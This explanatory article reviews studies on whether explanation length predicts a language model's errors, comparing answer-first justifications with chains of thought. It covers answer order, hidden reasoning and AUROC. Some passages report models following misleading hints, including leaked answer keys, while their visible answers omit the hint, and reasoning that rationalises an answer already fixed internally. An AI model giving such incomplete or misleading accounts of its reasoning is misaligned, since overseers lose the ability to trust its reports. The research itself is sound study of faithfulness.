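# Does the length of a model's explanation show whether its answer is right? Justifications written after a label compared with chains of thought

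## Reasoning before an answer and justification after it

Researchers and companies often use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to classify comments and classroom transcripts or answer exam questions. For each item, the model returns a category or an answer option, called its *label*. Many people also ask for an explanation so they can check the label against it. Length is easy to measure, and a longer explanation can look more careful. What the length could mean depends first on whether the model wrote the explanation before or after the label.

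An example from an early experiment shows the difference. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to decide whether one sentence implies another (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral), and to explain the decision. In one test item, three firefighters come out of a subway station in the first sentence and put out a fire inside a subway station in the second. The right label is neutral, because the firefighters may have been there for some other reason.

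A network that labelled first output "contradiction", with the explanation that the firefighters could not be "putting out a fire station" and putting out a fire at the same time. A network that explained first generated the sentence that the firefighters "may not be putting out a fire inside of the subway station", then output the label "neutral".

In the explanation-first case, only the explanation could influence the label, because the part of the system that chose the label received the explanation and not the original sentences. In the answer-first case, the label influenced the explanation. The system put its chosen label at the front of the explanation as a word and generated the rest to follow it. The odd remark about the fire station therefore came from the wrong label and had no part in producing it.

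Over the whole test set, the answer-first network got 84.0% of labels right, compared with just under 82% for the explanation-first networks. The explanations themselves were better when they came first. Among correctly labelled items in a hand-checked sample, 35% of the answer-first network's explanations were correct, compared with 64% for the better explanation-first network. However, Camburu and colleagues had tuned the answer-first network only for its labels.

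They named the two designs PredictAndExplain and ExplainThenPredict. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) credits them with the distinction and uses the now common names *predict-then-explain* and *explain-then-predict*. *Answer-first* and *explanation-first* are plainer terms for the same two orders.

Today's language models usually write label and explanation in one stream. They produce text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and compute each token from the prompt and the tokens already written. Position therefore settles what can depend on what. For an input $x$, an explanation $t$ and a label $y$, *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, gives the explanation-first case as

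$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, t).$$

The model draws the explanation, then draws a label that can depend on it. The answer-first case is

$$p(y, t \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(t \mid x, y),$$

where the term for the label contains no $t$. The request for an explanation is part of the prompt, so asking for one might shift the label. The words of the explanation cannot.

Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is a *chain of thought*. Text that it writes after the label, to say why the label fits, is a *justification*, which many papers call a post-hoc explanation or a rationale. Both are also called "reasoning" or "explanation", which causes much confusion. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had models label teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons and give a concise explanation in a field named "Reasoning",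 but they state clearly that they collected short justifications, not step-by-step reasoning. They were interested in *false positives*, items given a category that does not apply to them.

A chain of thought can also help a reader predict a model's other answers more than a justification does. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, collected both kinds of text from the same three models on the same reading-comprehension questions. A separate model then predicted how each of the three would answer a different question about the same passage. Justifications raised the share of exactly right predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24. Much of the larger gain probably came from information about the passage, since Llama's chains of thought added 24 points when used to predict Llama's own answers and 18 on average when used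 to predict the other models' answers.

Text written before a label can influence the label but may not. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activations just before the chain of thought began and looked for a direction that separated the coming "yes" answers from the coming "no" answers. On most tasks, that direction ranked a random question the model would answer "yes" above a random one it would answer "no" more than 90% of the time. The figure was lower for logical deduction, at 69% to 88%, and the chain of thought generally improved accuracy most on that task.

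Cox and colleagues then replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of answers changed. Planting a mistake in the chain of thought had a larger effect. On questions about anachronisms, it changed over half of every model's answers, although reasoning had improved accuracy little on those questions. So a model may follow a bad chain of thought even when it doesn't need one to answer. Cox and colleagues use "post-hoc reasoning" for a chain of thought written after the answer is already fixed inside the model. That is a claim about the model's computation, whereas "justification" here means only that the text comes after the answer.

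### Hidden reasoning before a visible justification

A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before its visible output. OpenAI's developer documentation describes "reasoning tokens" that the company's models generate before a response and that developers cannot read. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, also describes reasoning that comes before the response. According to that page, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and developers get either a summary written by a different model or no text.

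When someone asks a model with a hidden reasoning stage for a label and then a justification, the model produces a hidden chain of thought, then the label, then the visible justification, so "answer-first" describes only the visible output. The justification still comes too late to affect the label. But the model has already reasoned about the item by then, whereas a model without a hidden stage that names a label straight away has written no reasoning before its justification. The visible justification may repeat the hidden reasoning, compress it or leave out the decisive part.

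Users cannot always turn off hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject the setting that disables thinking, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort of "none". Some other models accept "none", and OpenAI lists classification among its common uses. With Anthropic's adaptive thinking, a model can skip thinking on a simple request, so some justifications in a batch of labels may follow hidden reasoning and others may not.

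Each answer can therefore have two lengths, one for the hidden reasoning and one for the visible justification. OpenAI reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens but not their text, and puts the range at a few hundred to tens of thousands. A justification may be a sentence or two. A finding about one length does not apply to the other. The classroom data of Ahtisham and colleagues contain only the visible text, even for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model and one of the four models they used.

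A visible answer can omit what the chain of thought mentions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 reasoning models with readable chains of thought on multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched the chain of thought and the visible answer in each case for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases, such words appeared only in the chain of thought, and this rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. They appeared only in the visible answer in 0.5% of the cases.

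Word matching is a crude measure here. A chain of thought thousands of tokens long has many more chances than a short answer to contain "source" or "pattern", possibly for unrelated reasons. Even allowing generously for this, the visible answer is a poor indicator of what the hidden text contained.

### Three questions about length

People easily confuse three questions: whether length causes correctness, whether it predicts correctness, and whether the explanation truthfully reports how the model reached its label. Answering one does little to settle the others.

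Testing whether the length of an explanation affects accuracy requires an intervention, in which an experimenter makes the same model write more or less about the same items and checks whether accuracy changes. This experiment makes sense for a chain of thought but has no purpose for a justification, because the model has already given the label when the justification begins.

Showing that length predicts errors requires less evidence. It is enough to take labels that have been checked for correctness and compare the lengths of the justifications for right and wrong ones. Length can predict errors without causing them. A difficult item might make a wrong label more likely and also lead to a longer justification. Difficulty would then be a *confounder*, a third factor that affects both length and correctness. Someone looking for errors may not care about the cause, provided that the difference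 holds on new items and other models. They should care whether another feature of the text predicts errors better. One candidate is *hedging*, wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "might" or "could".

Researchers call the truthfulness of an explanation its *faithfulness*. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful chain of thought as a path from prompt to reasoning to answer, and an unfaithful one as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the reasoning. There is evidence of both. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) lists experiments in which models followed a hint without mentioning it, and findings that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task.

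An explanation's length can distort measurements of its faithfulness. One common test inserts a random word into an item. If the label changes, the word mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation that copies out the whole item passes every time. Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with a stricter version that also counts mentions of words that made no difference. Longer explanations mentioned more words of both types, and differences in length alone could often account for apparent differences in faithfulness between kinds of model.

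A label can be wrong even when the explanation is faithful, because a model can accurately report that it relied on a misleading cue. A model can also invent a plausible reason for a label that happens to be right.

### How to measure a length difference

A few very long explanations can raise a group's mean length but have little effect on its median, the middle length when all are sorted. Someone who wants to use length to find errors needs to know how much the two groups overlap, and neither the mean nor the median shows this.

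*Cliff's delta* measures whether wrong answers tend to have longer explanations than right ones. Across all pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it is the share in which the wrong answer has the longer explanation minus the share in which the right answer does. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to have longer explanations. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) puts the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer explanation than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that ranking answers by length separates wrong from right no better than chance.

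Take three wrong labels with explanations of 30, 42 and 60 words, and four right ones with 20, 35, 42 and 50 words. That makes 12 pairs. The wrong label has the longer explanation in 7, the right one in 4, and one pair ties. Delta is (7 − 4)/12 = 0.25, and AUROC is 7.5/12 = 0.625. The general rule, for a delta that compares wrong with right answers in that order, is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{delta} + 1}{2}.$$

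If a paper subtracts in the opposite order, the sign of delta flips. An AUROC below 0.5 means that explanations tend to be shorter for wrong answers than for right ones, which would be an equally usable signal.

Papers often also report a *p-value*, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups did not really differ. It depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose delta is 0.05, so that AUROC is 0.525, barely better than chance. With 60 wrong and 240 right labels, the standard rank test gives a p-value of about 0.55, which is no evidence of a difference. With 6,000 wrong and 24,000 right labels, the p-value falls to about two in a billion, even though length is just as weak a signal as before.

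Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Someone checking them picks a length cut-off and flags every label whose explanation exceeds it.

| | Wrong labels | Right labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 140 | 640 | 780 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The cut-off flags 30% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, a statistically significant difference (p of about 0.002). Yet only 27% of the flagged labels are wrong, against 20% of all labels. The 220 flagged labels contain 60 errors, compared with the 44 expected in a random sample of the same size. The cut-off misses the other 140 errors, so anyone who trusts the unflagged labels because their explanations are short will accept a set in which 18% are wrong.

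## The belief that more reasoning helps, and tests of answer order

The belief that longer reasoning gives better answers grew out of work on prompts between 2022 and 2024. A typical prompt then contained a few example questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a short worked solution between each example's question and answer. Models given these prompts wrote out their own solutions before answering. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM and from 15.6% to 46.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

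The gain depended on the task and the model. On one-step arithmetic problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without worked solutions, and most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did worse with worked solutions. The experiment mainly compared reasoning with no reasoning, rather than different amounts of it. One side test came closer to measuring the effect of length by using worked solutions that an annotator had rewritten in a terser style. LaMDA, an older Google model, scored lower with the terse solutions on GSM8K (11.1% against 14.3%) but one to two points higher on three other sets of mathematics problems.

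Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, filled the prompt with the eight training problems whose solutions had the most steps. On GSM8K those solutions averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the examples that Wei and colleagues had written by hand. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.4% for GPT-3 and from 61.0% to 66.6% for Codex, OpenAI's model for programming. They also had the models write 50 solutions to each question and took the most common answer. Counting only the 30 to 40 solutions with the most steps worked better than counting all 50, and counting only those with the fewest steps worked worse.

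Fu and colleagues, who counted each line of a solution as a step, checked whether length alone could explain the gain. On MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, they chose the longest examples regardless of the number of steps. The prompt grew from 4,900 to 7,600 characters, but accuracy was 31%, compared with 42.5% for the examples with the most steps. On GSM8K, accuracy was 57% with the longest examples and 58.5% with those that had the most steps, a gap of three problems out of 200. Halving the characters per step while keeping the number of steps constant cut GSM8K accuracy from 58.5% to 51%.

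Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* that the length of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. They used GPT-4 to add steps to the example solutions without adding information, for instance by restating the question, explaining a word or checking the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.8% to 78.8%. In prompts without examples, they extended "Let's think step by step" with "you must think more steps", and accuracy rose from 64.1% to 76.1%. When they shortened the example solutions by merging sentences, accuracy fell to about the level of a prompt with no examples. A wrong intermediate result in an arithmetic example did little harm to accuracy.

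The paper's results are mixed. The extra instruction made no difference on three of the eight datasets, and adding steps to hand-written examples lowered accuracy on simple equation problems from 92.1% to 89.0%. The published figures also use whichever number of steps worked best on each dataset, which favours the longer prompts. On puzzles about flipped coins, one wrong step in an example often made the model's whole chain of thought go wrong.

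All three papers studied text that comes before the answer, and most of their experiments changed the prompt. If a better prompt also produces longer reasoning, that doesn't mean the longer outputs from any one prompt are more likely to be right. Since 2025, researchers have often found that a model's wrong answers have longer chains of thought than its right answers.

### Reasoning placed after the answer

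Wei and colleagues also tested whether worked solutions help only because they help the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case their position should matter little. They put each worked solution after its answer, so that the model answered first and reasoned afterwards. The table gives accuracy in percent for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, except in the robot task, where they used PaLM.

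| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning before the answer | Reasoning after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 29.5 | 36.7 | 30.7 |
| ASDiv (mathematics) | 40.1 | 46.6 | 38.6 |
| MAWPS (mathematics) | 43.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| Working out a date | 21.5 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Judging if a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Turning a request into robot actions | 80.8 | 91.7 | 83.3 |
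| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 49.0 | 99.6 | 50.2 |

Reasoning before the answer raised accuracy by 5 to 72 percentage points, while reasoning after the answer changed it by −5.8 to +3.5 points. The 3.5-point gain, on the sport task, is about as large as the variation from reordering the examples, and the 2.5-point gain on the robot task amounts to three of its 120 items. PaLM showed the same pattern on GSM8K.

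Another variant tested whether length alone helps. Before its answer, the model wrote a row of dots, one for each character in the equation that would solve the problem. LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K this way, no better than with no reasoning.

A model that writes from left to right produces its label before any of the justification that follows. With the same prompt and the same random draw, the label is therefore the same whether the model stops there or writes another thousand words. Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, so lengthening the justifications cannot raise it.

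Justifications for right and wrong labels could still differ in length. The cause would have to be something already present when the justification begins, such as the item, the prompt, the model's computation or the label itself.

Several models have made the well-known mistake of claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In the wrong responses that Xie (2024) examined in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, the first sentence always gave the answer and the rest justified it. Claude compared the two numbers correctly when asked normally, but got them wrong when told to answer first. In a small test with GPT-3.5, Xie asked 30 questions both answer-first and reasoning-first, and got contradictory answers to seven.

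### Experiments that swap the order

Answering first can greatly reduce accuracy when a task needs intermediate work. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues, 2022) used SCAN, an artificial task in which a command such as "jump twice and walk twice" must be converted into a list of single actions. The nine examples in the prompt needed at most 22 actions, while the test commands needed 24 to 48. The examples also numbered the repeated actions to help the model keep count. On 400 test commands, a version of GPT-3 got 95.2% right when it explained first and 30.0% when it gave the actions first.

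With the numbering but no explanations, the model got 22.5% right, so explaining after the answer helped only a little. The remaining 7.5-point difference may come from the explanations in the nine examples, which were in the prompt before the model answered.

On tasks that need less step-by-step work, the results are mixed. Camburu and colleagues' early network labelled sentence pairs slightly better when it answered first. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested two models that take both images and text, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers swapped the order of the answer and a short explanation and kept the rest of the instruction the same.

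On 1,075 easier questions about photographs, explaining first and answering first gave accuracies within two points of each other for both models. On 70 harder ones, Qwen did better when it explained first (80.0% against 75.7%, a gap of three questions), and LLaVA did better when it answered first (75.7% against 65.7%, a gap of seven).

Answer order had a larger effect when the models judged whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. For contradictions, Qwen's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA did better answering first, scoring 75.6 against 62.4. After Liang and colleagues trained both models further on examples with explanations, answering first scored one to five points higher for both models on all three labels. Before this training, explaining first had more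 often produced answers that a program could not read, which could have lowered its scores. The training removed most of these formatting errors, so they are unlikely to explain the later lead for answering first.

Whether the answer or the explanation comes first can also change which option a model favours without making it more accurate. In one test, models had to pick which of two images matched a caption. When the first image was right, Qwen scored 71.5% with the explanation first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second image was right, it scored 55.5% with the explanation first and 82.5% with the answer first. Averaged over both cases, its scores for the two orders were almost equal, at 63.5% and 62.5%.

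LLaVA nearly always picked the first image. When the second image was right, its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time, but it was correct only 0.8% of the time, so agreement between orders is not evidence of accuracy.

This matters for *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, a study of survey answers by Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), because questions about opinions have no right answers. In the study, three models answered questions about proposed affordable housing in the role of a person with a given political party and housing situation. Each model received 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. Each set had four main questions, so there were 360 comparisons per model between each explained format and the choice alone.

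| Model | Same choice as without an explanation, choice first | Same choice as without an explanation, explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

All three models changed their choices more often when the explanation came first. Gemma's average support fell by 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Phi-4's average barely moved because 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive. The study shows that writing an explanation first can change an answer, but not whether the change is an improvement.

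### Limits of the argument from order

When Phi-4 chose first and explained afterwards, about one choice in five differed from the choice it made without an explanation. The words of the explanation came too late to affect the choice, so the likely cause is the request for an explanation, which was in the prompt from the start. Chance may account for some of the difference, because each run drew its words at random, but probably not all of it. In the main part of the study, Phi-4's answers were identical across runs for at least half of the combinations of party, housing situation and question.

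The length a prompt asks for may matter in the same way. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares models' choices between risky options when the prompt asks for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or full mathematical reasoning. Asking for one sentence brought most models' choices closer to those of an ideally rational agent. Asking for longer reasoning often moved them further away again, although more than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. Comparing prompts in this way cannot separate the effect of the request from the effect of any text that comes before the choice. Anyone who changes the length of justification a prompt asks for should measure accuracy again, because the labels may change too.

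A model can also change its answer while explaining it. It might write "B", begin to explain, correct a mistake and finish with "so the answer is C". The text between the two answers then serves as a chain of thought for "C". Whether this affects measured accuracy depends on which answer the researcher's software records. Jin and colleagues kept the first piece of text that fitted the expected answer format, so they would miss the correction if "B" already fitted. The first answer is also kept when the output has a label field followed by a reason field, even if the reason contradicts the label.

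With a reasoning model, the argument from order applies only to the visible justification. An experiment that changes the amount of hidden reasoning tests chains of thought, even if the user sees the label first.

The argument also depends on the model writing from left to right, as most language models do. A masked diffusion model instead starts with a blank for every token in the output. In each round, it predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the most probable predictions and blanks out the rest for the next round. It can therefore settle the first word of the output after most of the others.

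Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, compared LLaDA, a diffusion model, with Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right. On GSM8K, LLaDA got about 55% right whether the answer or the reasoning came first, while Qwen got about 23% right when it had to answer first. Across three sets of problems, answering first cut Qwen's accuracy by as much as 67% in relative terms, and LLaDA's by at most 14%. Dream, another diffusion model, fell between the two on GSM8K. Its developers built it from the weights of a left-to-right model, which may be why it was more sensitive to order than LLaDA.

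To see when LLaDA settled its answers, Yu and colleagues gave it arithmetic problems of increasing difficulty and let it fill in the output over 256 steps. Although the answer came first in the output, LLaDA settled it after about 10 steps for a simple sum and about 203 for the hardest formula. When they forced LLaDA to fill the blanks from left to right, it settled even the hardest answers by about step 13. Settling later did not guarantee a right answer, since almost all of its answers to the hardest formula were wrong. But text that appears after the label can affect the label in such a model, so the length of that text could in principle affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues also found that LLaDA's advantage weakened when the output was very long, so longer text is not necessarily better.

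### Reasoning that continues after the decision

Part of a chain of thought may, like a justification, come after the model has settled on an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for the point where the model settles. They recorded a full chain of thought, then cut it off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. This gave them a series of answers to each question, from one with no reasoning to one with all of it.

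Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The results varied widely between tasks. The answer stayed the same throughout in 97.7% of cases where the model had to pick a software tool from a list, 58.6% of multiple-choice questions, and only 19.4% of mathematics problems with a numerical answer. Labelling comments or transcripts also means choosing from a fixed list, so it may be closer to the first two tasks, but Datta and colleagues did not test labelling.

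The pattern also held on harder problems. On three demanding tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer. In another experiment on the original tasks, a simple classifier used Qwen3-4B's internal activations to predict whether the model's current answer would be its final one. Using these predictions to stop the model early cut about 500 tokens per question on the multiple-choice and mathematics tasks and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

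Not all of this later text is useless. The last change of answer is known only in hindsight, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, even though the same check might have caught an error on another question. The experiments also covered only models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and Datta and colleagues caution that results may differ for much larger models or much longer reasoning.

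Other evidence suggests that models often lean towards an answer early. Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer from its activations before the chain of thought began. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly models favoured each answer option before any reasoning. In their main analysis, which tested Mistral-7B on everyday-knowledge questions, a strong initial preference went with shorter reasoning that more often supported the preferred option. When the model was confidently wrong, reasoning seldom corrected it. Accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions was 71.1% without a chain of thought and 69.0% with one. On algebra problems, where an initial preference is less useful, a chain of thought raised accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%.

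The total length of a chain of thought therefore combines text that helped to settle the answer with text that came afterwards. Two chains of 1,000 tokens can contain very different proportions of each, if one model changes its answer near the end and the other never does. The later text resembles a justification, but the model can still change its answer while writing it. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B briefly switched to another answer and back about twice per chain of thought.

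## Length and correctness when the reasoning comes first

Wrong answers tend to follow longer chains of thought than right ones. Researchers have found this on mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and medical exam questions, in small and very large models. This can be true even if more reasoning improves answers. The relationship they find between length and correctness depends largely on whether they compare answers to different questions, compare repeated answers to the same question, or change the length themselves.

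### Answers to different questions

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, tested two small reasoning models, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each model answered every question ten times. R1-Distill was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, and DeepScaleR is R1-Distill with further training on mathematics. The table gives the average length of the models' responses in tokens.

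| Model | Problems | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |

Question difficulty explains part of the gap. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH problems that both models got right all ten times. It averaged 2,833 tokens on problems that only DeepScaleR got right all ten times. All of its answers in both groups were right, so mistakes cannot account for the extra length.

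But length did not keep rising with difficulty. On MATH problems that neither model ever solved, DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens, fewer than the 6,646 it averaged on problems that it sometimes solved but R1-Distill never did. Su and colleagues suggest that models may not detect how hard such problems are, or may lack the knowledge to get further.

The experiment also stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer is long and wrong, which widens the gap. Wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens, so this probably happened often.

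Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, allowed most models about 32,000 tokens per response on six sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all responses close to the limit were wrong. Among responses that finished well short of the limit, longer ones were also wrong more often, especially above 10,000 tokens. The trend was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, than in models trained to imitate written solutions.

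These results combine easy and hard problems. R1-Distill got 84.9% right on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and 22.3% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The AIME would supply more long responses and more wrong ones even if length were unrelated to correctness within each set.

### Repeated answers to the same question

A language model usually draws its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Comparing those attempts holds the question's difficulty constant.

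In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two versions of R1-Distill, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They dropped problems on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong, then compared the average lengths of right and wrong responses to each remaining problem. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. The paper's evaluations limited responses to 16,000 tokens, so responses cut off at that limit may account for some of the difference.

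Su and colleagues ranked the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest. Accuracy peaked between the shortest and the fourth shortest response, depending on the model and the problem set, and then declined. The shortest response was right on more than 60% of questions for every model and problem set.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) collected 50 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, so the shortest chains were not always the most accurate. Average accuracy over all 30 problems followed the same pattern after the researchers put the lengths for each problem on a common scale.

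The same researchers also had the model multiply numbers of different sizes. However much it wrote, it always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and nearly always failed with numbers of more than 12. Accuracy varied with length only for numbers of seven to 11 digits. When a model is always right or always wrong, the length of its reasoning can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

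### How a chain of thought gets long

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* suggests two ways that a long chain can end in a wrong answer. The model may start with a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it during a check and settle on another.

Yi and colleagues give an example of a model getting stuck. In a problem about two dog walkers, R1-Distill kept getting $x = 0$, which the problem rules out. It reread the question, tried a new interpretation, got zero again and began another attempt with "Wait".

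A chain can also keep growing after the model has found the right answer. When solving $x = \sqrt{11 - 2x} + 4$, R1-Distill found the only solution, 5, and checked it by substitution. It then went over its factoring again, solved the equation by another method, got the same result and began checking for false solutions again. Researchers call this *overthinking*, which wastes tokens but can still end in a right answer.

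Yi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce such text. The model wrote eight responses to each training problem, and a response earned more reward for being right and for being close in length to the shortest right one. Responses from the 7-billion-parameter model became about 62% shorter, while accuracy rose on the kinds of mathematics problem used in training and barely changed elsewhere. The share of text that came after the right answer first appeared fell by 15 to 20 percentage points.

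They also had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the sentences by purpose, and reported less checking and less exploration of alternatives. Those figures are less reliable because the prompt in the paper's appendix gives some categories the wrong definitions. For example, it defines "Exploring Alternatives" as necessary calculations.

Comparing attempts at the same problem cannot show that extra length causes errors, because the data fit two explanations. Su and colleagues suspect that continuing after a right answer gives the model more chances to go wrong. Alternatively, an early wrong turn may cause both a long search and a wrong answer, in which case stopping sooner would save tokens without correcting the answer.

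### Experiments that change the length

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, the researchers cut off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GSM8K at limits between 64 and 1,024 tokens and made it answer from what it had written so far. Without a limit, the model averaged 1,388 tokens. The researchers could remove nearly half of its output without substantially lowering accuracy, so much of the reasoning on these fairly easy problems neither helped nor harmed the answer. They warn against concluding from these results that longer reasoning is useless, since a problem too hard for a short chain may still need a long one.

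Running the same model with and without long reasoning shows how much the reasoning can help. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, did this with Qwen3 models, which have a setting that turns long reasoning on or off.

| Qwen3-8B | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, long reasoning off | 1,200 | 84.5% |
| MATH-500, long reasoning on | 5,251 | 95.7% |
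| AIME, long reasoning off | 5,005 | 19.4% |
| AIME, long reasoning on | 16,058 | 72.2% |

With long reasoning turned on, responses were three to four times as long, and far more of them were right. But within each setting, wrong answers on MATH-500 tended to be longer than right ones. The AUROC for length, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.868 with long reasoning on and 0.838 with it off. So a model can gain from reasoning at length even though its longest responses are the most likely to be wrong. The setting changes the kind of reasoning as well as the amount, so length alone may not explain the improvement.

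According to Althoubi, in *Does Thinking More Always Help?* Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that forcing reasoning models to continue past the point where they would normally stop made the models' answers more varied and less accurate.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) varied only the length of the text before the answer, but they did not test whether length affects accuracy. They took 24 short factual questions, such as "What color is snow?", and recorded the answers that Google's Gemma 4 gave with no reasoning. They then filled the reasoning space with a count ("1, 2, 3…") of up to about 20,000 tokens and put the same answer after it. At each length, they checked that this was still the model's most probable answer.

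Because the answer was fixed, its correctness could not change. Braun and colleagues measured how the padding affected several scores meant to estimate a model's uncertainty. Scores that sum a value over all tokens rose as the count grew. Scores that average over tokens moved towards the value for the count itself, and a score based on only the first token hardly changed.

Adding text unrelated to the question can thus change an uncertainty score a great deal. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model writes more because a question is hard for it. Counting involves no search, and the model could answer these easy questions without reasoning.

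### How well length identifies wrong answers

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, propose using length to judge how far to trust an answer. Althoubi reports that their AUROC for length was 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 in models without reasoning training. They concluded that reasoning training makes length informative.

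Althoubi tested this claim with 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, collecting eight answers per problem from each model. The table counts Qwen3 with long reasoning on and off as separate models. Its last column is the AUROC for MATH-500 minus the loss Althoubi reports on the other four benchmarks combined.

| Model | Long reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 | 0.709 |
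| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.838 | 0.727 |

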